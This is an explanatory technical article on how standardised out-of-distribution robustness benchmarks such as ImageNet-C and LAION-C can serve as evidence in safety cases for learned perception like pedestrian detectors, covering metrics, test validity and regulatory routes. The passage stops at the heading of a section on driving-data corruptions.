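# Standardised out-of-distribution robustness tests as evidence in safety cases for learned perception

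## Learned perception, unfamiliar inputs and safety cases

Learned perception is software, usually a neural network trained on examples, that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian here". Manufacturers build it into cars, aircraft and medical scanners. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers collect images in which people have labelled the pedestrians and adjust the network until its output matches the labels. The network then tends to work well on new images that resemble the training images and less reliably on others. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is unlike the training examples, or that appears more or less often than it did in training. An OOD robustness test measures how much of its performance a system retains on such inputs.

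Researchers have published many standardised tests of out-of-distribution robustness. Regulators increasingly ask manufacturers for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A test score's value as evidence in a safety case depends on how well what the test measures matches what the manufacturer has to show. The two differ more often than one would expect from the vocabulary they share.

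### What a trained detector does

A camera-based pedestrian detector can trigger emergency braking in a car. Its input is an image, represented as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Its output is a list of boxes, each with a position, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the car acts only on boxes that score above it. A miss is a pedestrian with no box above the threshold, and a false alarm is a box above the threshold with no pedestrian in it. Lowering the threshold removes some misses but adds false alarms, which can also hurt people because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The detector can also put a box in the wrong place. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) address this weakness by tying the measure of misplacement to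 the safety goal and adding a conservative correction step after the neural network.

The confidence score is easy to misread. In an ordinary classifier the last layer produces one number *z* for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that sum to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

So the score compares only the classes that the developers trained on, with no option for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog a truck if some of the dog's features happen to match those that separate the two vehicles. They also trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. A common method of detecting unfamiliar inputs, which measures how far an input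 lies from the training examples in the network's internal features, scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the network had not learned them.

### The reference distribution

An input is OOD only relative to a reference distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs and their correct labels occur in some chosen source, usually the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection. A distribution Q is OOD relative to a distribution P if, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region of inputs and labels holds more than δ of Q's probability and an arbitrarily small share of P's. Loosely, almost everything drawn from Q would practically never be drawn from P. For example, photographs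 of cars are OOD relative to a data set of labelled animals.

For safety work the definition is too strict. Suppose that 1% of a detector's training images show dusk, and that a fleet in a northern winter does 40% of its driving at dusk. Every dusk scene has precedents in training, so nothing is OOD in the strict sense, and yet the average error could rise steeply. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, use a wider sense and sort the changes by which probability moves:

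- In a covariate shift the inputs change, p(x), while the right answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays as it was. A camera system trained by day and used at night is their example.
- In a label shift the set of labels changes, as when a new class of object appears on the road.
- In a concept shift the inputs stay the same and the labelling changes, because somebody has redefined a label.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of shift count as out-of-distribution (OOD). According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detection uses the term only for new classes, though some includes changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution, because "dog" is still the right answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, use blurred images as OOD data. They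 also show how hard it is to draw the line. As they raised the brightness factor of a standard set of small test pictures from one to four, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These results do not show at which step the pictures left the distribution. An "OOD score" therefore means very little unless it is reported with its reference distribution and kind of shift.

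### The edge of the training data and the edge of the ODD

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as road type, weather and light. Engineers define it in words and ranges of values. The training data have their own limits, which depend on what the collectors happened to photograph. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the ODD, which people describe by its weather, road features and traffic, from the statistical distribution of the sensor data, which depends on the ODD but is not identical to it. Two sensors on one car can share an ODD and still produce quite different data.

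The pedestrian detector's specification might cover daylight driving in any weather, including snow, while its training images were taken by day and night in a city where it did not snow. Driving conditions could then be inside or outside the training data, whether or not the specification covers them.

| Scene with a pedestrian | Inside the ODD? | In the training data? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
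| Clear day | Yes | Yes | Specification and data both cover the scene |
| Snow by day | Yes | No | The manufacturer promises performance without a single training example |
| Clear night | No | Yes | The detector may well work, but nobody has argued that the car is safe |
| Snow at night | No | No | Neither specification nor data cover the scene |

An alarm that compares inputs with the training images would go off in daytime snow, where the car is supposed to drive, but not on a clear night, when it isn't supposed to drive. Keeping the car inside its ODD therefore requires a separate check, such as a light sensor. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) lists "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as separate requirements on the inputs that reach a network.

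Other papers do not clearly separate leaving the operational design domain (ODD) from departing from the training data. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) uses "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably and defines the domain by the training data. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, moves from leaving the ODD to drifting away from the training data as if one monitor could detect both. In a well-run project, the boundaries of the ODD and the training data would lie close together. In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the ODD to guide both the collection of training data and the monitoring of inputs in service. On that view, if daytime snow is in the specification but missing from the training data, data collection has failed, and the developers should either collect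 images of snow or remove it from the specification. Sometimes the specification is at fault instead. According to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), novel data in aviation usually point to an ODD that engineers characterised insufficiently.

Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to make the same distinction. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD but may lie outside what the model has learned. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. That sign lies well within the range of the training data, so a comparison with the data may well not reveal the gap. Such gaps are ordinary. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified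 127 of its 50,000 training images.

### Staying right and raising the alarm

Robustness means that the system still gives the right answer on a changed input. EASA defines it as maintaining the level of performance "under all foreseeable conditions" and counts OOD cases among the adverse conditions; the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 has its own definition of OOD robustness. OOD detection is the separate ability to recognise that an input is unfamiliar, so that the system can warn, hand over or stop. In daytime snow, a robust detector still draws its box around the pedestrian. A system with good OOD detection might miss the pedestrian but signal that its output is unreliable, and the car could then switch to a second network trained on other data or another sensor, or go into an emergency mode.

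Which ability matters more depends on the type of shift. A network could still classify a blurred road sign correctly. If the sign is of a kind that was absent from training, none of the available labels is correct, and the best possible result is to detect that the sign is unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues conclude that a monitor may have to handle the two cases differently.

A robustness test compares the system's answers with the correct ones, first in ordinary and then in changed conditions, and reports the drop in performance. A detection test measures how well a detection method separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, regardless of whether the system's answers are correct. The method gives each input *x* a score S(x) and flags it if the score reaches a threshold λ. The usual summary, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly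 drawn familiar one. A network can pass either test while failing the other. For example, a network that answers correctly in snow but flags nothing passes the robustness test and fails the detection test.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting a network's errors. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and measured how many of the network's errors it would catch across 27 OOD data sets and two network designs. With images of new classes, the easiest case for such a detector, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the experiments, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. With changed conditions, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The 7% figure depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in the test, so it does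 not predict the share of errors a detector would miss on a real road. But a better detector would not close the gap, because the simulated one was already perfect.

Training for one ability can also weaken the other. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) compared several detection methods with a plain baseline, and all except the paper's own new method did worse than the baseline on shifted data. The two abilities do not always conflict, though. Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) also helps detection, even when the test includes changed conditions.

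Neither kind of score measures safety. Hodge and colleagues complain that some authors treat "in-distribution" as if it meant "safe". They give the example of a ground robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings are unfamiliar to it but have no bearing on whether it hits anything. Conversely, a system that performs correctly 99% of the time can still be dangerous if the hazards are in the remaining 1%.

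### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers usually use a safety case to connect a score with a hazard. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a safety case as a justification that a system is safe for a given application in a defined operating environment. It consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Engineers used to write safety cases as plain text but, according to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), moved to diagrams because of poor safety documentation in cases including the Clapham rail and Piper Alpha oil platform disasters. Claims-Argument-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation are now common notations. Both break a top claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence.

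Here is an invented fragment for the pedestrian detector:

- **Claim:** in daylight, in any weather that the specification allows, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within braking distance.
- **Argument:** the claim holds if it holds in each type of weather, if the test images for each type represent what the car will meet, and if the tested network is the one in the car.
- **Evidence:** test results for each type of weather, including 12 misses among 20,000 pedestrians in real snow.

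If the test used clear images with software-added snow instead of real snow, the number of misses might be the same, but the argument would also need separate evidence that failures in artificial snow predict failures in real snow. Most of the difficulty with published benchmarks concerns test validity, the degree to which a result supports the conclusion drawn from it.

Real safety cases have the same shape on a larger scale. The top claim for the machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it within the ODD. *The missing link* (2021) offers a template for driving perception in which the claims are upper limits on probabilities. It splits the rate of dangerous misperception into the rate in each condition and the frequency of that condition:

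overall miss rate = Σ (frequency of condition × miss rate in that condition)

If 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen in snow, and the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in snow and 0.1% otherwise, snow accounts for about half of all misses. A robustness test can supply the 5% miss rate, but the 2% share of encounters has to come from weather records and driving data.

A written safety argument can still be incomplete. When Cheng and colleagues translated their own semi-formal case into a form that a theorem prover could check, they found that claims were missing. A safety case can also become outdated, because the environment changes while the system is in use. Hodge and colleagues therefore want independent testers to verify the model before deployment, and monitors to log any violation afterwards that would invalidate the case.

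### Four routes to official standing

A benchmark is a data set with a task and a scoring rule. It is used to rank systems, usually has no pass mark, and is voluntary. A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out agreed requirements or methods. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A regulation is legally binding. A published test can start as a benchmark and later gain official weight in one of four ways.

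The most rigid approach is to set a fixed test and pass mark in law. The regulator chooses both, every applicant faces the same test, and a product that fails does not reach the market. The regulator must be confident in advance that the test is valid for every product it covers, including designs that do not exist yet. Correcting a mistake means amending the law.

A test can instead form part of a recognised standard or means of compliance, which an applicant may follow or replace. European aviation has detailed rules for this. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* explains that "acceptable means of compliance" are non-binding but carry a presumption of compliance, so authorities must accept that an organisation which follows them complies with the law. An organisation that chooses another method loses this presumption and has to demonstrate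 compliance itself. In areas such as air operations and aircrew licensing, it also needs approval before it uses the alternative. The official test is therefore optional, but following it is usually easier.

An authority can also qualify a test tool, such as an image set with its scoring software, for a stated use. It examines the tool rather than any product. Later applicants can then rely on the tool's results for that use without defending the tool again. The qualification covers only the stated use. For example, qualifying a set of snow images for comparing two versions of one detector would not establish that the set can show either version is safe.

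Finally, the applicant can choose the evidence and an assessor can judge it, as in a safety case. UN Regulation No. 185 makes the safety case the basis for approving automated driving. The applicant may use any published test, but no test is guaranteed a particular weight. The applicant has to show why the chosen test, images and pass mark support the specific claim, and the assessor needs enough expertise to disagree. Common reference points would help both, but they are scarce for OOD detection. Hodge and colleagues find benchmark frameworks and data sets for image analysis, but standard baselines are still missing in other domains.

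## ImageNet-C: how an image-corruption benchmark is built and checked

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled as one of 1,000 kinds of object. Researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) to measure how much worse classifiers do when noise, blur or bad weather degrades a picture. It is still widely used, and *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as a standard benchmark. ImageNet-C cannot directly test a pedestrian detector, because finding people in a street is a different task from classifying a photograph, but researchers have since applied the same corruptions to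 driving data.

### The images and the training rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich started from ImageNet's validation photographs, which classifiers do not see in training. They wrote 15 functions, each of which damages a photograph in one way:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
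- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption functions has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable damage to a nearly unrecognisable image, so every photograph has 75 corrupted copies. Where possible, the functions also vary at random. For example, the fog function generates a new fog pattern for each photograph. Every copy keeps the original label because the corruption doesn't change which object is shown.

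The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) applies the corruptions in memory instead and warns that this can change the results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. A safety case that cites a score would therefore have to identify the exact files.

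Developers may train a classifier on ImageNet and any other data they choose, but they should not train it on the 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had shown that a network trained on one type of blur did not cope with other types, so training on the test corruptions would inflate the score without making the network robust in general. Developers who do train on them should say so. Developers may use other distortions, such as uniform noise, and the usual cropping and mirroring. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

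### From 75 error rates to one score

Let E(s,c) be the share of pictures that a classifier mislabels under corruption *c* at severity *s*. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides the classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. This gives the corruption error (CE) for one type of corruption:

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s,c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s,c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 types:

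mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE(c)

A classifier can get a low mCE simply because it is good at classifying pictures of any kind. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on undamaged pictures first and compares only what the corruption has added:

Relative CE(c) = Σ_s [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σ_s [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Here is an invented example for fog, with error rates in per cent:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum, severities 1–5 |
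|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 12 | 18 | 24 | 31 | 40 | 50 | 163 |
| Baseline | 43 | 50 | 62 | 75 | 86 | 92 | 365 |

The corruption error is 163/365, or 44.7%. The relative corruption error is (163 − 60)/(365 − 215) = 103/150, or 68.7%. So the new classifier makes fewer than half as many mistakes in fog as the baseline, but fog adds about two-thirds as many errors to its total as to the baseline's. Both figures are ratios to the baseline, not error rates. The new classifier mislabels 32.6% of foggy pictures on average and half of them at the highest severity, which can't be worked out from the 44.7%.

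The two scores diverged in the first published results as well. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%. But its relative mCE was 105.0%, meaning corruption added slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better network designs had raised accuracy in general but barely changed robustness itself.

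### What the average hides

An mCE hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's 76.7% is an average that includes 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur. Average accuracy can hide such differences too. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists ImageNet-C accuracy for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, and for methods that adapt CLIP while it is in use. One method, TDA, barely changes average accuracy, from 25.7% to 25.8%, but it lowers accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6% and raises accuracy on pixelated pictures from 33.0% to 38.8%. Because pictures taken in low light tend to be noisy, TDA looks like a poor choice for a camera that has to work in the dark.

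The mCE also arbitrarily gives all 15 corruption types the same weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions that occur with their real-world frequencies. For a safety case, an engineer would need the error rate for each type, weighted by how often that condition occurs in the ODD. The score also treats all mistakes alike, so confusing two dog breeds counts the same as mistaking a person for a post.

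*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 types of corruption to test models that answer questions about pictures. It keeps the mean corruption error (mCE) for ranking models, but recommends the worst drop and the rate of severe failures for judging the risk of deployment. It also replaces AlexNet, the reference model in ImageNet-C, with a different model for each of its two main data sets, so its mCE values are not comparable with those of ImageNet-C or between the two data sets.

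### New photographs of the same kind

Classifiers can be less accurate on new pictures than on the original test set, even when the new pictures are uncorrupted. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Every classifier did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

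Chance could explain only about one point of that. Another suspect was over-tuning, since developers had spent years adjusting their networks to the old test set. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. The ranking hardly changed either, and a straight line described the results well (in percentages):

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

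Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their candidate pool, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the gap to how the pictures were chosen. Pictures were selected by how often human labellers agreed that they showed their class, and noise in that measure made the new set harder than intended. After correcting for this, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A drop on natural pictures can therefore result largely from how the test set was assembled, which matters when natural test sets are treated as the gold standard for judging artificial ones.

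### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models' accuracy on shifted data often has a straight-line relationship with their accuracy on data like their training data. They trained more than 3,000 models of many designs, tested each on both kinds of data, and plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

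| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The newly collected photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | Cameras at new sites | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 0.536 |
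| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Breast-tissue slides | Slides from another hospital | No precise trend |

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Suppose that there are two classes, that each forms a round cloud of data points, and that a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ while also nudging them in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of the shift,

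Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. With α/γ = 0.7, an ordinary accuracy of 95% becomes about 87.5% and one of 99% becomes about 94.8%.

Under the model, the linear relationship should fail when the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Adding equal, independent noise to every pixel does this, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph normally vary together. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

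The tissue slides are the most worrying exception. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. The line also failed for one split of the wildlife data, and some networks pretrained on other data deviated from it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when data are noisy and contain irrelevant features that a network can learn to rely on, higher ordinary accuracy can go with lower accuracy under shift.

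If a known line relates accuracy on an ordinary test to accuracy under a particular shift, a developer can use the ordinary test to predict accuracy under that shift. Otherwise, the developer has to test under the shift itself. Nobody can yet tell reliably in advance whether the line will hold, so a safety case could not simply assume that it does.

### Do artificial corruptions predict natural shifts?

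Because better classifiers tend to do better on everything, a robustness score has to add something beyond ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this extra part effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy expected from ordinary accuracy

They took the expected value from a curve fitted to networks without any special robustness training. For example, according to the line for the new ImageNet photographs, a classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy should score about 68.6% on them. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

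Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 artificial and natural conditions. Among classifiers with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on the new photographs (r = 0.24). For adversarial attacks, tiny changes that an attacker computes to fool a network, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but none was consistent. Only training on larger and more varied data helped against several natural shifts, and not always. In the best case, it reduced the drop on the new photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

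A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), reached a much more favourable conclusion. It examined networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same ordinary street pictures. The researchers tested them on those scenes with artificial corruptions at severity 3, and on real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average performance on the two sets correlated at 0.759. The correlation between artificial and real snow was 0.867, even though the artificial snow looks unlike real snow to a human observer. It was only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did.

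The two results conflict less than they seem to. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of general accuracy before correlating, and Agnihotri and colleagues did not, so differences in general accuracy raise their correlation. The natural shifts also differ, since the new ImageNet photographs show no particular weather. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers need not collect shifted pictures, which seems too strong given their own figures for fog and night. A correlation across networks also concerns their relative performance, while a safety case requires the number of misses. A pedestrian detector could rank first in both artificial and real snow and still miss far more people in the real snow.

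### Training that resembles the test

Mintun and colleagues suggest that results are mixed because robustness carries over between corruptions that a network represents similarly, and often not between others. They tested this on data augmentation. ImageNet-C bars training on the test corruptions, but augmentations may closely resemble them. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture gives an effect much like motion blur, and networks trained on such pictures did better on motion blur, though it was not in their training data.

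To measure closeness, Mintun and colleagues recorded how each alteration changes, on average, the internal features of a trained network. They then took the distance from a corruption to the nearest of many sampled augmentations:

distance = min over augmentations a of ‖F(a) − average F(corruption)‖

where F is the recorded change. With nine simple alterations they formed all 512 possible combinations and trained a network on each. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6. The nearest sample matters more than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. A small share of similar pictures in training was enough.

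Next they built an alternative to ImageNet-C, using the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least like the originals. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets (58.1% and 57.7%). All the augmentation methods they tried did worse on the new set, by between 0.7 and 7.3 percentage points. The ranking also changed. Patch Gaussian had a lower error than AutoAugment on ImageNet-C (49.3% against 55.0%) but a higher one on the new corruptions (56.6% against 55.7%). Five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new set was not simply harder.

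Mintun and colleagues therefore treat the list of corruptions as a test set with only 15 members. They recommend holding back whole types of corruption that differ from those used in development. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied are too similar to the original 15 for this purpose. An assessor of a safety case could likewise choose some corruptions only after the manufacturer has finalised the network.

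### Web-scale training and the loss of unseen corruptions

The rule allows any other training data. This mattered little in 2019, when most classifiers trained on ImageNet alone. Many vision models now train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, some of which are noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of web pictures, and easily found examples like those in ImageNet-C. Developers can therefore train a model on these corruptions by using LAION, without breaking the rule.

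Indirect evidence suggests that such exposure helps. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared networks trained on real photographs with networks trained on computer-generated pictures, which largely lack these flaws. Shot noise reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs from 80.1% to 56.3%, and that of its counterpart trained on computer-generated pictures from 42.9% to 5.1%. The counterpart was much less accurate even without added noise, so exposure to noise is probably not the whole explanation.

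Li, Klein and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions that hardly occur on the web, so that models trained on web images would again face unfamiliar ones. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The others cover it with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, break it into vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, or lay a checkerboard of light and dark over it. Each distortion is applied at five intensities to 273 pictures in each of 16 broad classes, giving about 131,000 test pictures in total. LAION-C is at a distance of about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, on a standard measure of distance between image collections computed from a network's features.

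They also checked that the distortions left the pictures recognisable. Training one large network on the distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained the information needed to recognise them. In a laboratory, 19 people saw distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each. The best person got 55.2% right and the average was 47.0%, compared with 67.5% for the best network.

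The finding that networks outperform humans needs careful interpretation. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that networks succeed by using the background. A pedestrian detector that inferred people from pavements would be dangerous in another way. The corruption is also unrealistic, because no car camera will ever record a mosaic of other photographs. If a model has been trained on most of what the web contains, a corruption that is certain to be new to it will almost inevitably be strange.

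Whether the loss of novelty matters depends on the claim. A manufacturer can train its detector on fog and still use the test to support a claim that the detector works in fog, provided that the test pictures are new and the fog is realistic. But past exposure removes most of the test's value as evidence that the detector will cope with conditions nobody thought of.

Exposure is also difficult to trace. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) describes a network trained on only 1.2 million ImageNet pictures to imitate DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million. It slightly outperformed a DINOv2 model of the same size on ImageNet-C. An inspector who looked only at the network's own training pictures would find no web data. Software that tries to detect whether a model trained on a given test set is little help so far. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found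 that such detectors for language models were right in just over 60% of cases.

### Where leading models stand

Newer models have a lower mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C than ResNet-50, which scored 76.7%. The large DINOv2 model scored 31.4 and the small one 54.3. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did best on ImageNet-C among the models compared in *DINOv3* (2025). It also gained 13 points over DINOv2 on ObjectNet, a set of unaltered photographs of objects in varied scenes, so the progress extends beyond artificial corruption. Li, Klein and colleagues found that ImageNet-C scores had levelled off among strong models, while LAION-C still separated them. Weaker or unadapted models still have plenty of room to improve, as CLIP's 25.7% accuracy shows.

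General-purpose models that take both text and pictures have had less consistent results. GPT-4o scored 54.1% on LAION-C and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, close to the best human, but their makers have long since replaced both models. On *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7 on familiar pictures and 74.9 and 58.9 on two sets of unfamiliar ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated, so the linear relationship between the two found for classifiers may not extend to these models.

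Mild damage also has measurable effects. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday image edits, such as compression and brightness changes. The edits shifted the models' numerical summaries of each picture enough for the researchers to call the models generally non-robust, and reduced the accuracy of software built on those summaries. *BRUCE* (2026), which uses scientific images, found that InternVL withstood corruption notably well but declined more than any other model when testers removed the relevant parts of the image step by step. A dirty camera lens could corrupt a detector's images or hide relevant parts of them.

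### The case for artificial tests

Despite these many weaknesses, artificial corruptions are still worth testing, mainly because the tester controls what changes. The corrupted picture differs from the original in one known respect, so if the classifier gets only the original right, the corruption caused the error. Photographs of real snow also differ in light, traffic and clothing. Testing at graded severities also shows roughly where performance starts to collapse, which is hard to learn from snowy photographs.

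The second advantage is repeatability, since anyone with the files can run the same test on another network and compare the results. Natural test sets are much harder to reproduce, as the dispute over the new ImageNet photographs showed. The corrupted images also need no new labels, because the original label still applies as long as the corruption has not hidden the object. Finally, researchers can generate as much fog as they need without waiting for it. Taori and colleagues, whose results did most to weaken confidence in artificial tests, say explicitly that they do not want researchers to abandon them.

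For a safety case, failures on such a test are more useful than passes. A pedestrian detector that performs badly under mild artificial blur has a weakness that its developers must explain or repair, but if it passes, they still have to show that real blur resembles the artificial kind.

Probabilistic robustness is another way to score artificial changes. Instead of a fixed list of corruptions, it uses random changes δ to a single picture *x* and asks how often the classifier still gives the correct label *y*:

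PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

where δ comes from a stated distribution and stays within a set distance. Adversarial robustness is stricter, since a single harmful δ within that distance counts as a failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods on this measure with 229 models and seven data sets. Adversarial training, which uses worst-case changes, usually improved both kinds of robustness but lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Methods aimed at probabilistic robustness kept clean accuracy higher and gave up some protection against attacks.

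A probability suits a safety case better than a ratio to AlexNet, because engineers can state how certain they are of it. If 3,000 independent random changes to a picture produce no error, the true error rate for that picture is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for the distribution from which the changes were drawn. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use small changes around each picture, and thick fog alters a street scene far more.

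## Robustness benchmarks for driving scenes

A car's perception system has to detect and locate many objects in one image, so robustness tests for driving need different labels and scores from those used in ImageNet-C. Some tests add artificial corruptions to existing driving data, while others use recordings of real roads in fog, snow or darkness. A third kind includes objects that were absent from the training data, to test whether the system can detect that they are unfamiliar.

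### Scores for boxes and for pixels

An object detector draws boxes, while a segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as road, person or sky. The basic measure for both is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by prediction and label / area covered by either

If a box has the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, the shared area is 0.75 of a box and the combined area is 1.25, so the IoU is 0.6. For segmentation, researchers usually compute the IoU of each class over all the test images, then average over the classes to get the mean IoU (mIoU).

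In detection, a box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the detector's confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over classes. Because AP covers all confidence thresholds, it does not give the number of objects missed at the single threshold used in a car.

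### Corruptions added to driving data

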